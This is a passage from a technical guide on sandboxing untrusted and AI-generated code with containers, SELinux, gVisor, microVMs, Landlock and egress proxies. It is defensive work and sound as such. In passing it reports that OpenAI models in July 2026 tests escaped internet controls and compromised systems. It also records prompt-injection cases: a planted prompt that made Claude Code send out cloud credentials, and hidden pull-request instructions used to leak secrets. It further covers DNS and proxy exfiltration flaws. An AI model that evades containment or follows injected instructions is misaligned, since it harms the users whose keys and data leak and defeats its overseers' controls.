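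Agents also change their environment as they work. In TechTarget's *NanoClaw AI agents find a home in Docker Sandboxes*, Cavage says that containers are designed for a fixed image, while an agent begins by installing packages and modifying files. Docker Sandboxes let the agent use `sudo` freely. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, the virtual machine is the security boundary, so limiting the agent's rights inside it matters less.

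Docker wrote its own virtual machine monitor because Firecracker runs only on Linux, and many developers use macOS or Windows. A proxy on the host checks outgoing connections and adds passwords and keys to approved requests, so the agent can use a service without receiving its password or key.

The agent still needs the user's project files. By default, it can write directly to the project directory on the host, including the scripts that Git runs when the user commits a change. A hostile agent could add a command to those scripts that later runs outside the microVM. With the `--clone` option, the agent works on a private copy and can't modify the original, but it can still read everything in the project directory, including any saved passwords.

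Docker sells the product, so it has reason to stress the weaknesses of containers. Its April article says there is "no tradeoff", but Docker's *Architecture* says the sandboxes use more resources because each one needs a virtual machine and a daemon. They also don't share images, so several sandboxes may store copies of the same files.

The loss of speed may be small for long tasks. In Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026), a guest author timed one website build at 1 minute 45 seconds on the host and 1 minute 29 seconds in the sandbox, and attributed the difference to chance.

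### When a hardened container is enough

For many programs, a separate kernel isn't worth the extra memory and maintenance. Containers share one kernel and draw on the same pool of memory, so a server can usually run more containers than virtual machines. Administrators also have only one kernel to update. In *Docker Sandboxes vs. Containers*, Sekaran and Selajev recommend containers for packaged applications, automated builds and short-lived jobs, even though they are writing for a company that sells microVMs.

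Graphics processors are another reason to choose a container over a microVM. An operator can give a container access to the host's graphics driver through a few device files. With a microVM, the operator often has to assign the whole graphics processor to one virtual machine, and not every VMM supports this. gVisor falls between the two, and Tan and colleagues found it easier to use with graphics processors than microVMs are. However, sharing the driver exposes a large amount of the host's kernel code to the container.

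Default containers also stopped most of the privilege-escalation exploits in Lin and colleagues' 2018 study, and the analyst's command is stricter than the defaults. The study is weaker evidence now that AI systems find many kernel flaws, but someone who writes a careless or mildly dishonest script is unlikely to use a previously unknown kernel exploit.

The choice also depends on what the operator is protecting. If the analyst mainly worries about the contents of `/srv/data`, `--network none` does more than a separate kernel. If the machine holds keys to a company's servers, gVisor is worth the small overhead for a script that runs for a few minutes, though moving the job to a machine without keys would be better still.

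The table below extends the scale of trust in Docker's guest article to cover more hostile code. The last row follows Fedora Magazine's advice to run software that might be dangerous in a full virtual machine, preferably in the cloud.

| Degree of distrust | Example | Suitable boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Very low: the team has reviewed the code | The company's own web service | Ordinary container |
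| Low: some parts come from outside | A build that downloads public packages | Hardened container with SELinux |
| Moderate: nobody has reviewed the code, but a person supervises it | The stranger's script, or an AI assistant whose commands a person approves | Hardened container with SELinux, or gVisor if the machine holds valuable secrets |
| High: the code changes constantly and runs unattended | An AI agent that installs packages and starts containers | MicroVM, or gVisor if the agent doesn't need its own Docker daemon |
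| Very high: some of the code probably comes from attackers | A public service that runs code for many customers | MicroVM for each customer, with SELinux confining the VMM |
| Extreme: the operator expects an attack | Malware, or an AI model in a test of its hacking skills | Full virtual machine on a separate computer with no secrets and no route to other systems |

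## How do AI systems sandbox the code they run?

Agents that run on a user's computer mostly restrict their commands with operating-system features that don't require administrator rights. Hosted services tend to run code in managed containers, gVisor or virtual machines. Hardly any of these systems depend on SELinux, and some container tools turn it off.

The right level of access depends on the code. A script that a model wrote needs less access than a package installer, which has to download files.

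### Scripts that the model writes

An agent often runs a script seconds after the model writes it, before anyone has read it. The script may contain a mistake, or someone may have manipulated the model by putting instructions in text it read.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a test from February 2026. A researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and the employee ran it. Alongside ordinary set-up steps, the prompt included instructions to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside server. The agent did this in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instructions came from the agent's own user, filters for suspicious requests had little to detect.

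The analyst's hardened `docker run` command can be used unchanged for model-written scripts. The container has no access to the host's home directory or the network, so the script couldn't find the credentials or send them anywhere. On an SELinux host, the custom type `analysis_script.process` also stops it from creating internet sockets.

### Packages that an agent installs

Agents can install software they find missing. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models a Docker container with internet access, Python and a few scientific libraries. In one chemistry task, a model had to work out molecular properties from the names of compounds. Without being told which software to use, it installed a Python package, and when that failed to load, it installed Java and a library that turns chemical names into structures.

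This freedom generally made strong models better at their tasks, but each package also contains code from strangers, and some installers run part of that code immediately. In August 2025, attackers published altered versions of Nx, a popular JavaScript build tool. The installation script in these versions searched developers' machines for keys and cryptocurrency wallets, and asked AI coding agents on those machines to help.

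An installer needs the network but not the data, so the analyst can install packages in a separate container:

```
docker run --rm --user 1500:1500 --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  -v /srv/deps:/deps:Z analysis \
  pip install --no-cache-dir --target /deps pandas
```

User 1500 has to own `/srv/deps`. The analyst then adds this line to the hardened command, which has the data but no network:

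```
-v /srv/deps:/deps:ro,Z -e PYTHONPATH=/deps \
```

A malicious package can still falsify the charts, but it can't send the data anywhere.

The cloud version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also separates set-up from the agent's work. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the set-up phase installs packages with the network on. Codex then removes the user's secrets, and the agent works offline by default. This keeps the secrets from the agent, but a malicious installer would have access to both the secrets and the network, so it is safest to supply only the secrets that installation requires.

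### Tool servers and skills

A tool server is a program that gives an agent extra functions, such as searching a database. Most use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for requesting these functions. A skill is a reusable procedure for a certain kind of task, written as instructions, code or both.

Anyone can publish skills for AI agents. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses the ClawHavoc campaign, in which attackers placed nearly 1,200 malicious skills in a major agent marketplace. The skills stole access keys, cryptocurrency wallets and saved browser credentials.

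A local tool server should have its own container with only the files it needs:

```
docker run -i --rm --network none --read-only \
  --user 1500:1500 --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  -v /srv/tool:/work:Z chart-tool
```

The `-i` flag keeps the container's standard input open, so a local MCP server can exchange messages with the agent through standard input and output, without a network. When SELinux is enabled, category pairs also prevent the servers from accessing each other's private files.

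The scripts in a skill can run in the same kind of container as model-written scripts. A skill's instructions are harder to contain, because the agent may follow them using access it has outside the container. Remote servers pose another problem, because their owners can change them after the user has approved them. Anthropic recommends trying unreviewed servers on fake data first.

### Code that arrives with a model

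Loading a downloaded model can run code. Many models for PyTorch, a machine-learning library, come as pickle files. Python's pickle format can include instructions to call any function, and Python follows these instructions while it loads the file.

In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported that two models on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, contained pickle files that connected to an attacker's server. The site's scanner had not flagged the files as unsafe because the attackers had compressed them in an unusual format.

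Hugging Face's Transformers library also has a `trust_remote_code` option that lets it run Python files from a model's repository, which some new kinds of model need. The safetensors format avoids the pickle problem because it stores only numbers and descriptions, but it doesn't stop this option from running custom code.

Neither kind of code needs the network once the files are on the machine. The analyst can download the whole repository to `/srv/models` without loading it, then label it so that containers can read it but not change it:

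```
sudo semanage fcontext -a -t container_ro_file_t '/srv/models(/.*)?'
sudo restorecon -RF /srv/models
```

The hardened command then needs one more line:

```
--mount type=bind,src=/srv/models,dst=/models,readonly -e HF_HOME=/tmp/hf \
```

`HF_HOME` gives Transformers a writable place for its copy of the custom code.

### Where the boundary can go

A system can draw the boundary around each command, each tool, each session or the whole agent.

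| Boundary around | What it protects | What the code can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Each command | The rest of the machine, including the agent's own program | Project files that something outside the sandbox runs later |
| Each tool | Other tools' files and credentials | The agent's decisions, through the tool's answers |
| Each session | Other users and later sessions | Everything in the same session, including files that arrive later |
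| The whole agent | The host, even from tool servers | The agent's program, settings and credentials |

Claude Code's built-in sandbox isolates each shell command, but Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* warns that tool servers and hooks run outside it. A hook is a command that the agent's program runs automatically at certain moments, so sandboxed code that can add one can run commands with the user's full rights. Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime, which can enclose the whole agent, blocks writes to some of the places where hooks can be added, such as Git's hooks directory. On Linux it lists the blocked paths at launch, so it does not cover repositories that the agent creates later.

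A hosted service can easily give each session its own container and delete it when the conversation ends. But a malicious package installed at the start of a session could still be running when the user uploads a confidential file, and could read it.

Anthropic tells users to put the whole agent in a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime before they turn off its permission prompts. This usually puts the agent's credentials inside too, and OpenAI warns that a malicious project can steal them if Codex runs there without its own sandbox.

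The two layers can be hard to combine. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* notes that Claude Code's command sandbox works in a reduced mode inside containers, and that Cursor, another coding agent, needs kernel features that a container may not provide.

### Why the supervising program should sit outside

Each agent has a supervising program that sends the conversation to the model and runs the commands the model generates. This program also sets the restrictions for each command and often keeps the log. If external code could change the program, that code could lift its own restrictions and delete the record of what it did. The program must therefore be protected from tampering, which is also a requirement for Anderson's reference monitor.

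Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex's main program runs outside the sandbox with the user's ordinary rights and starts each command with fewer rights. Any process that the command starts has the same limits.

Anthropic has tried two ways of sandboxing Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. At first the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, so no program outside could exempt it from the sandbox's restrictions. But if the virtual machine failed to start, the agent couldn't respond. Anthropic later moved the supervisor out of the virtual machine and left code execution inside. Anthropic says this reduced security only slightly, because the virtual machine still controls which files and networks the code can reach.

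A supervisor outside the sandbox is also a risk, because it has the user's permissions and reads files from untrusted projects. Claude Code used to load a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so a downloaded repository could include a hook that ran on the host immediately. Anthropic received three reports of such flaws between mid-2025 and January 2026, and Claude Code now reads those settings only after the user agrees.

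### What the main coding agents use

Coding agents originally asked the user to approve each risky step. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of requests and became less attentive as requests accumulated. Its sandbox reduced requests by 84%, because commands inside the sandbox can run without approval. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) reports that sandboxed agents at Cursor stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones.

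| Agent | Linux | macOS | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | bubblewrap | Seatbelt | Linux sandbox inside WSL2 |
| Codex | bubblewrap and seccomp | Seatbelt | Its own sandbox, or the Linux one inside WSL2 |
| Cursor | Landlock and seccomp | Seatbelt | Linux sandbox inside WSL2 |
| Gemini CLI | Docker, Podman, gVisor or LXC | Seatbelt, Docker or Podman | Its own sandbox, Docker or Podman |

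Seatbelt is Apple's built-in sandbox, and WSL2 runs Linux inside Windows. Bubblewrap starts a program in new namespaces that contain only chosen directories. Landlock is a Linux Security Module that lets a program restrict itself. The choice of sandbox changes quickly. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) reports that Codex still used Landlock on Linux in November 2025.

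None of the four agents relies on SELinux. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, comes closest, because Podman and Docker can give its containers SELinux labels. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* shows how to set `label=disable`, which removes SELinux confinement from the whole container, although the guide describes it as turning off labelling for mounted directories. The guide also tells people who run Gemini CLI inside a container to mount the host's Docker socket, which gives code in that container a way to become root on the host.

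The defaults matter as much as the mechanism. Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user enables it. If a required package is missing, Anthropic says, commands run without the sandbox. Claude may also ask to repeat a blocked command outside it. Two settings close these gaps:

```
{ "sandbox": { "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false } }
```

Codex applies its sandbox by default. In both products, sandboxed commands can read most of the user's files, including the analyst's private keys, unless the user blocks reading of specific paths. Blocking is worth doing for keys, because otherwise their main protection is the block on network access, which doesn't apply to commands the user allows to go online.

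### Why desktop agents rarely use SELinux

SELinux requires root access to load a policy and label files, and many developers don't have it on their work computers. With Landlock, a program without root access can list the directories it will need and have the kernel block access to everything else. The restriction also applies to every process the program starts afterwards, and none of them can remove it. The program can choose different directories for each command without changing any labels on the disk.

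Even these tools sometimes need an administrator to set them up. Bubblewrap usually depends on user namespaces, which recent Ubuntu versions restrict through AppArmor. Anthropic suggests an AppArmor profile that permits user namespaces only for bubblewrap. OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives a command that lifts the restriction for every program on the machine, which is easier but less safe.

The delay a sandbox adds also matters, because an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, and even a third of a second for each would be noticeable. Haugland rejected virtual machines on macOS because of their start-up time and memory use.

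SELinux also exists only on Linux, and many developers use macOS or Windows. Containers don't solve this on a Mac, because they can run only Linux programs there.

Windows has integrity levels, which are somewhat like SELinux labels and stop less trusted processes from writing to more trusted files. Wiesen considered marking the project directory as low integrity so that Codex could write there, but every other low-integrity process could then have written there too, much as `:z` opens a directory to every container. OpenAI instead created separate Windows users for the agent's commands and a firewall rule that keeps one of those users offline. This requires administrator rights once, during set-up. Google chose integrity levels for Gemini CLI on Windows, and according to its guide, the changed levels remain after the session.

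### Sandlock

Sandlock, an open-source sandbox from May 2026, combines Landlock and seccomp under one set of rules. Wang and Zheng (2026) designed it for developers' own machines. It requires Linux 6.12 or later, but not root privileges, container images or control groups.

Sandlock sets some rules before a program starts, such as which directories the program may read. It passes these rules to Landlock, and the kernel enforces them on its own. Other decisions depend on the details of a particular request, such as which server the program is trying to contact. For these, seccomp pauses the program and notifies a supervisor outside the sandbox.

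Suppose the analyst's script may contact only one server and calls `connect`:

1. The kernel pauses the script and notifies the supervisor.
2. The supervisor copies the requested address from the script's memory.
3. It checks the copy against the list of permitted servers.
4. If the address is on the list, the supervisor obtains its own handle to the script's socket and makes the connection, using the copied address.
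5. The script continues with a connected socket, or receives an error.

This avoids the kind of race condition that affected Janus, because the kernel never reads the address from the script's memory again.

Sandlock can also chain programs that have different rights. One program could read `/srv/data` without network access and pass only a summary to another that can go online but can't read the directory. The kernel enforces this separation, but it can't detect secrets in the summary.

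Wang and Zheng measured it on a laptop-class processor:

| Test | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a trivial program | About 1 ms | About 6 ms | About 44 times as long as Sandlock |
| Redis database, writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of the unsandboxed speed |
| One short network exchange, with the supervisor checking each message | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs |

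The extra 35 microseconds hardly matter when a request to an AI model takes at least a tenth of a second. Ten checks of the rules, such as trying to read a forbidden file, all gave the right result. But the designers chose the checks themselves and didn't include a determined attack. Wang also works for the company that develops Sandlock.

A program running in Sandlock still shares the host's kernel, and Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from what Sandlock defends against. They recommend microVMs for hostile code from many customers. Sandlock's memory limits are also weaker than those of control groups, because its supervisor counts the memory a program requests and can miss some kinds of growth in memory use.

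### Hosted services and Kubernetes

A hosted service controls its own servers, so it can use a stronger boundary without asking users to install anything. In Anthropic's chat application, Claude runs code in a gVisor container that lasts for one session. Cloud sessions of Claude Code run in virtual machines. Codex's cloud version uses what OpenAI calls isolated containers. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises companies that build their own agents to use isolated computers such as virtual machines. Neither company presents SELinux as part of these boundaries.

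Companies that run agents on their own clusters can use Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project. When a developer requests a sandbox, the software provides one within milliseconds from a set it started in advance. It also manages storage and deletes expired sandboxes.

Despite its name, Agent Sandbox doesn't add a security boundary. Red Hat, which sells a version of it, says that sandboxed code uses the node's kernel unless the administrator chooses another runtime, such as Kata Containers. In Red Hat's demonstration, malicious code escaped from a standard sandbox but not from one that used Kata. Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* shows how to add gVisor instead of Kata.

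Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, gives an example configuration. Its main lines, slightly shortened, are:

```
runtimeClassName: gvisor
automountServiceAccountToken: false
securityContext:
  runAsNonRoot: true
containers:
- name: runtime
  securityContext:
    allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
    readOnlyRootFilesystem: true
    capabilities: {drop: ["ALL"]}
```

The second line keeps the cluster's access token out of the sandbox. Ordinary pods often receive this token without needing it. The rest resembles the analyst's hardened command. Podala Narasimha hasn't measured how well the design resists attacks.

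On nodes with SELinux enabled, the policy normally confines ordinary sandboxes and those that use Kata, but probably not those that use gVisor.

### RamaLama

RamaLama is an open-source tool from Red Hat's developers that runs AI models in Podman or Docker containers. It detects the machine's graphics processor, downloads a suitable image and starts the model in it.

RamaLama's defaults are mostly well suited to running an untrusted model. `ramalama run` mounts the model read-only, drops all capabilities, sets `no-new-privileges`, turns off the network and deletes the container afterwards. `ramalama serve`, which makes the model available to other programs, needs a network connection.

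But RamaLama turns SELinux separation off by default, even though Red Hat's engineers also maintain the container policy. This is probably for convenience, because RamaLama keeps models in the user's home directory, which `container_t` can't read, and because graphics processors need extra permissions. The `--selinux` option of `ramalama run` turns the separation back on. To see which settings apply, a user can run this with the name of a model:

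```
ramalama --dryrun run MODEL
```

It prints the container command without running it. If the output contains `label=disable`, SELinux won't confine the model.

### Graphics processors

A graphics processor (GPU) is the hardest device to share with a sandbox, because the code has to use a large driver in the host's kernel. For an NVIDIA GPU, a container usually needs the device files `/dev/nvidiactl`, `/dev/nvidia0` and `/dev/nvidia-uvm`. AMD's equivalents are `/dev/kfd` and files under `/dev/dri`. The container also needs libraries that match the driver's version, so NVIDIA's Container Toolkit mounts them from the host.

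Programs control the driver through `ioctl`, a general-purpose system call for devices. The details of a request are often in memory that seccomp can't read, so a filter can't easily separate safe requests from dangerous ones. SELinux can control whether a container may use the device, but it can't make the driver safe.

On a typical SELinux system, NVIDIA's device files have the type `xserver_misc_device_t`, which `container_t` can't use by default. The analyst can check the labels and turn on a boolean that permits this type:

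```
ls -Z /dev/nvidia*
sudo setsebool -P container_use_xserver_devices on
```

A broader boolean, `container_use_devices`, permits every kind of device that somebody mounts into a container. Both affect other containers too. If only one program needs the GPU, the analyst can leave the booleans off and add a rule to that program's own policy module:

```
(allow process xserver_misc_device_t
  (chr_file (getattr ioctl map open read write)))
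```

People often use `label=disable` instead. When SELinux blocks a device, the result is usually an error about a missing GPU or driver, with no mention of SELinux, and turning off the label makes the error disappear. NVIDIA's own instructions for Podman include the option in their example command. The container then has access to a large driver without SELinux's protection.

The software that sets up GPU access can also have flaws. In July 2025, the security company Wiz disclosed one in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, CVE-2025-23266. With a three-line Dockerfile, an attacker could build an image that ran code as root on the host. The image set an environment variable that made one of the toolkit's helper programs, which ran outside the container, load a library from the image. SELinux probably wouldn't have stopped this, because the helper normally runs in the container runtime's unconfined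 domain.

gVisor can put a check in front of the driver. Its `nvproxy` feature passes on only the driver requests that it recognises, but a bug in one of those requests still affects the host. The settings matter here too. The installation command in a guide by gVisor (2026) for running several agents with GPUs turns on all of the driver's functions, raw network packets and access to the host's Unix sockets. An analyst who needs only calculations can replace `all` in its `--nvproxy-allowed-driver-capabilities` option with `compute,utility`, and leave out the options for packets and sockets.

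## What can sandboxed code still leak or damage?

Sandboxed code doesn't need to escape to misuse the access the operator gave it, so a stronger boundary, even a separate kernel, doesn't prevent that misuse. The code can send data over a permitted connection, run up bills with a key it was given, or damage files it is allowed to write to. It can also leave behind a file that does harm when a program outside the sandbox later opens or runs it.

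The analyst's hardened command leaves little to misuse, because the script has no network, no keys and one writable directory. AI agents usually need more access. A coding agent has to contact a model, download packages and edit a project that people then build and run on their own machines.

### Why SELinux and container networking are blunt tools

Suppose the script must fetch exchange rates from one website. Docker can connect the container to a network or leave it offline, and host firewall rules can limit the connection to chosen addresses and ports. But many websites share their addresses with unrelated sites, and the addresses change.

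SELinux can stop a process from creating sockets, or limit it to ports of a certain type. But a port rule that lets the code reach an exchange-rate site on port 443 also lets it reach an attacker's server on that port.

Neither Docker nor SELinux can check what the script sends. The script normally encrypts a web request before passing it to the kernel, so firewall and SELinux rules can't distinguish a request that reads a page from one that uploads `sales.csv`. Blocking all network access works well if the code doesn't need it. Otherwise, the sandbox needs a filter that can read the requests.

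### How OpenShell filters requests

An egress proxy is a program that all outgoing connections have to pass through. OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source sandbox for agents, includes one and uses a network namespace to block any other route to the internet. Like Sandlock, it also restricts file access with Landlock and system calls with seccomp.

Suppose an agent in the sandbox runs `git` to download a project from GitHub:

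1. The proxy asks the kernel which program file opened the connection, and also looks up the programs that started it.
2. It compares the file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, with the one it recorded when the program first connected. If someone has replaced the file since then, the proxy refuses the connection.
3. It looks for a policy entry that lists both this program and this destination. If there is none, it refuses.
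4. If the entry has rules for web requests, the proxy decrypts the request and checks its method (such as GET for reading or POST for sending) and its path.
5. It forwards the request or returns an error, and logs the decision.

NVIDIA's *Security Best Practices* describes how the proxy identifies programs. The policy entry for this example, adapted from NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox lets me restrict an AI agent to only git*, would be:

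```
project_download:
  name: project-download
  endpoints:
    - host: github.com
      port: 443
  binaries:
    - path: /usr/bin/git
```

With only this entry, `git` can't contact any other host, and `curl` can't contact GitHub.

To make access read-only, NVIDIA suggests allowing GET and blocking methods that write. This works for many services but not for Git, which uses POST for both downloads and uploads, so Git rules need to be based on the request path.

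### What gets past the filter

A permitted website can still receive stolen data. If the agent is allowed to upload to GitHub, it can upload `/srv/data` to a stranger's repository. Even under a read-only rule, a program can leak small amounts of data in each web address it requests.

Long lists of permitted hosts make this worse. Docker warns that the default list in Docker Sandboxes, its microVM product for agents, includes broad entries such as `*.googleapis.com`, which covers many services besides AI models.

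*Docker Sandboxes* on stack.watch lists a flaw from October 2026 that let sandboxed code add its own credential to a request alongside the one from Docker's proxy. Some services might then have treated the request as coming from the attacker's account, which could expose the data in the request.

Data can also leave by routes the filter doesn't cover. Docker Sandboxes checked web connections against its list of permitted hosts but forwarded every DNS lookup (the request that turns a website's name into an address). According to OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), untrusted code could therefore hide data in the names it looked up, and an attacker who ran the DNS server for those names could read it.

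Some AI models look for such gaps themselves. During internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, OpenAI models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

### Requests for wider access

An OpenShell sandbox starts with no outside access, and nobody can predict every host an agent will need. When the proxy refuses a connection, it returns an error that describes the missing rule. The agent can then propose a narrow rule, which a developer approves or rejects from outside the sandbox. If the developer explains a rejection, the agent can use the explanation to draft a narrower request.

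The agent can explain why it wants access, but its explanation can't authorize that access. This follows the principle of mandatory access control, under which a restricted program can't change its own rules.

The weak point is the person approving the requests. Anthropic found that people pay less attention to permission prompts as the prompts accumulate. Docker's *17,600 Actions* argues that a person can't keep up with thousands of actions at machine speed.

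OpenShell can therefore approve some rules automatically. Red Hat, which offers it as a developer preview in OpenShift AI 3.5, lists four conditions that block automatic approval:

- The rule reaches internal addresses, including those from which cloud machines get their credentials.
- A protocol that the proxy can't inspect would reach a host for which the sandbox has credentials.
- A program could use credentials at a destination it couldn't reach before.
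- A program could use a new method, such as DELETE, at a destination where it already has credentials.

These checks protect credentials well but seem to protect ordinary data less. A rule that lets a program contact an unfamiliar website without credentials might pass all four checks, and the program could then send the analyst's sales figures to that site. The analyst should probably leave automatic approval off for any sandbox that contains private files.

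The University of Cambridge, which sells neither product, gives its developers similar advice. Its guidance for Docker Sandboxes recommends starting with a profile that permits common development services and blocks everything else. Each project then lists any extra hosts in a small file stored beside its code, where colleagues can review the changes.

### Red Hat's test of OpenShell and Kata

In July 2026, Eitan Geiger of Red Hat tested OpenShell and Kata Containers, which runs each pod in its own virtual machine. Geiger set up three pods on an OpenShift 4.21 cluster with the same image, coding agent (OpenCode) and model (Gemma4-31b). One ran in Kata, one in OpenShell on the ordinary runtime runc, and one in OpenShell inside Kata. OpenShell's policy allowed connections only to the model's server. A separate pod acted as the attacker's server and logged everything it received.

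The first attack was based on Microsoft research from June 2026, which showed that instructions hidden in GitHub pull requests could make agents leak secrets. Geiger prepared a harmless-looking patch with hidden instructions in its description, then directly ran the command that a deceived agent would have run, rather than relying on a model to follow the instructions. The command sent the pod's environment variables, where programs often keep keys, to the attacker's server.

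The second attack used Copy Fail, the kernel flaw that lets a process change the cached copy of a file it can only read. Geiger tried to alter a harmless text file that came with the image. Geiger then used runc to start a new container from the same image on the same machine and read the file there to see whether the change had spread. Geiger cleared the machine's file cache between tests so that one result couldn't affect the next.

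| Attack | Kata only | OpenShell only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending environment variables to the attacker | Data leaked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Changing another container's file with Copy Fail | Blocked | Succeeded | Blocked |

The results match the designs of the two products. Kata doesn't filter network traffic, so the command worked normally inside the virtual machine. OpenShell depends on the host's kernel, so it couldn't stop an exploit of a flaw in that kernel. In Kata, the exploit didn't change the file even inside the pod, because the file system that supplies the pod's files doesn't share the host's cache with the guest.

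Red Hat labels the successful Copy Fail attack "host compromised". In the test, a change spread from one container to another, which is serious, but Geiger didn't go on to take control of the host.

Running the command directly is a fair test of a network filter, since the filter should work even if the model has been deceived. The test doesn't show how often this agent would have followed the hidden instructions, or whether it would have found another way to send the data.

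Geiger doesn't report any pod's SELinux settings, so we can't tell from the test whether an SELinux rule against the kernel's cryptographic sockets (AF_ALG), which Copy Fail needs, would have stopped the second attack. The Kata pod also had no network filter, and an ordinary cluster firewall rule might have blocked the attacker's server without OpenShell. Red Hat promotes both products, and for each one Geiger chose an attack it was designed to stop.

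Geiger's further warning, that blocking AF_ALG sockets with seccomp would break the TLS libraries programs use to encrypt web connections, looks too broad. OpenSSL, a very widely used TLS library, normally encrypts data within its own process and uses AF_ALG only through an optional component. Docker began blocking these sockets by default in May 2026, and the failures that followed its first fix came from blocking `socketcall`, not AF_ALG. A program that depends on these sockets would still need an exception.

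### Keeping credentials outside

A stolen key can keep working long after the operator deletes the sandbox. Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University published 300 container images containing decoy keys for Amazon's cloud, OpenAI and Anthropic to measure how quickly attackers use keys they find. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) reports that in the first 100 images, bots used more than half of the Amazon keys within a minute and all of them within 15 minutes.

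Bots watching public image registries can use an exposed key before anyone can reliably cancel it by hand. A key stolen from a private sandbox might remain unused for longer, but the analyst should still never build a key into the `analysis` image.

Keys are safest outside the sandbox. In April 2026, the sandbox company Daytona learned that code in its sandboxes could read the key of the account that had started them. The key was in a process's memory, and the default image let users become root without a password. Daytona's *Security Advisory* (2026) reports that the company fixed the flaw the same day.

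In Docker Sandboxes, the proxy on the host adds the real key to the agent's requests, so the agent can use the key without receiving it. Similarly, sandboxed code can't copy the user's SSH key, which Git often uses to log in, but it can have the host log in with that key while the sandbox is running, according to @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃*, a Japanese summary of an article by Docker.

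Each key should therefore allow as little as possible, to limit the damage if the protection around it fails. A GitHub token might grant only read access to one repository, and a key for an AI model might have a spending limit and expire after a day. In the Stony Brook study, bots emptied the accounts behind unrestricted OpenAI and Anthropic keys, but never used the restricted keys to run a model.

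### The Docker Sandboxes credential flaw

On 30 November 2026, Docker fixed a flaw that could send keys from the host to an attacker even though the agent stayed inside its virtual machine. Peyton Kennedy found the flaw and describes it in Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*. It involves kits, which are packaged agent configurations that developers can download from other people.

A kit can request access to one of the developer's keys. From version 0.43.0, Docker Sandboxes recorded which service the developer had approved and which web domains could receive the key. But when the agent made a request, the proxy checked only that the developer had approved the service, then sent the key to whatever domains the current version of the kit listed.

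An attacker could therefore publish a harmless kit, wait for developers to approve it, and then change the destination in an update. The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) reports that Kennedy tested this with a dummy Anthropic key and a server on his own machine. The key arrived unencrypted, and the developer would have seen no new prompt. The log recorded an allowed connection but not the key. Deleting the sandbox didn't cancel the approval.

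Thirteen services share the faulty code, including OpenAI, GitHub and Google, though Kennedy tested only Anthropic's. As of 1 December, nobody had reported a real attack. Kennedy rates the flaw 6.9 out of 10 on the current severity scale, and Docker rates it 5.6. For an individual developer, the damage depends mostly on what the key allows. Keys stored with the usual command are available to every sandbox on the machine by default, so one malicious kit could steal a key that many projects use.

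Version 0.55.0 makes the proxy enforce the approved destinations. Updating doesn't make a leaked key safe again, so anyone who used a third-party kit with an affected version should replace the keys that the kit could use. PCQuest also recommends checking bills and repository activity.

SELinux wouldn't have helped, because the proxy was sending a key it was supposed to handle over a connection it was supposed to make. The mistake was letting external code choose the destination after the developer had approved a different one.

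### Files that other programs use later

Sandboxed code that can write to a project directory can attack the host even if the sandbox has no flaws, because many development tools automatically run files from the project. Docker advises reviewing files such as Git hooks, build files, editor tasks and AI tool settings before using a project that an agent has changed.

Developers often check an agent's work with `git diff`, which doesn't show changes to some of these files. It omits Git hooks, for example, because they are in the `.git` directory.

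Git's settings can also specify programs to run. Until version 0.50.0, Docker Sandboxes ran some Git commands on the host without disabling such settings. An agent that could write to the project could use them to choose a program that would later run with the user's full rights.

Even if the agent works on a separate copy of the project, the user still has to review the changes before merging them, because a malicious build file does the same damage whether the agent writes it directly into the original project or the user merges it in.

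Read-only mounts are a good defence, but only if the software enforces them correctly. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026) describes a flaw that left some directories writable from inside Docker Sandboxes, even though the user had mounted them as read-only. The analyst should also back up important files.

The analyst's `/srv/out` should contain only charts, which makes it much easier to check than a software project. Two commands list anything unexpected:

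```
find /srv/out ! -type f ! -type d
find /srv/out -type f ! -name '*.png'
```

The first finds links and other special files. A link could point to a private file, which a copying program that doesn't check for links would then read or overwrite. The second finds files that don't end in `.png`. For example, a chart saved as a web page could contain code that sends data to a server when the analyst opens it in a browser.

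A file's name doesn't prove what it contains, and a picture can exploit a bug in an image viewer. To be more careful, the analyst can convert the charts to a simpler format in another offline container and open only the converted copies.

### Separating network access from private data

Installing packages in a separate container keeps the installer away from private data, but a package's code may still run while the network is on. Downloading the packages first and installing them offline avoids this.

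Suppose the stranger's project comes with a list of packages and a set of tests in `/app/tests`. The analyst first stores the options that every stage needs, using the Bash shell:

```
SAFE="--rm --pull never --user 1500:1500 --cap-drop ALL
  --security-opt no-new-privileges --read-only --tmpfs /tmp
  --memory 2g --memory-swap 2g --cpus 2 --pids-limit 100"
```

The first container downloads the packages:

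```
docker run $SAFE \
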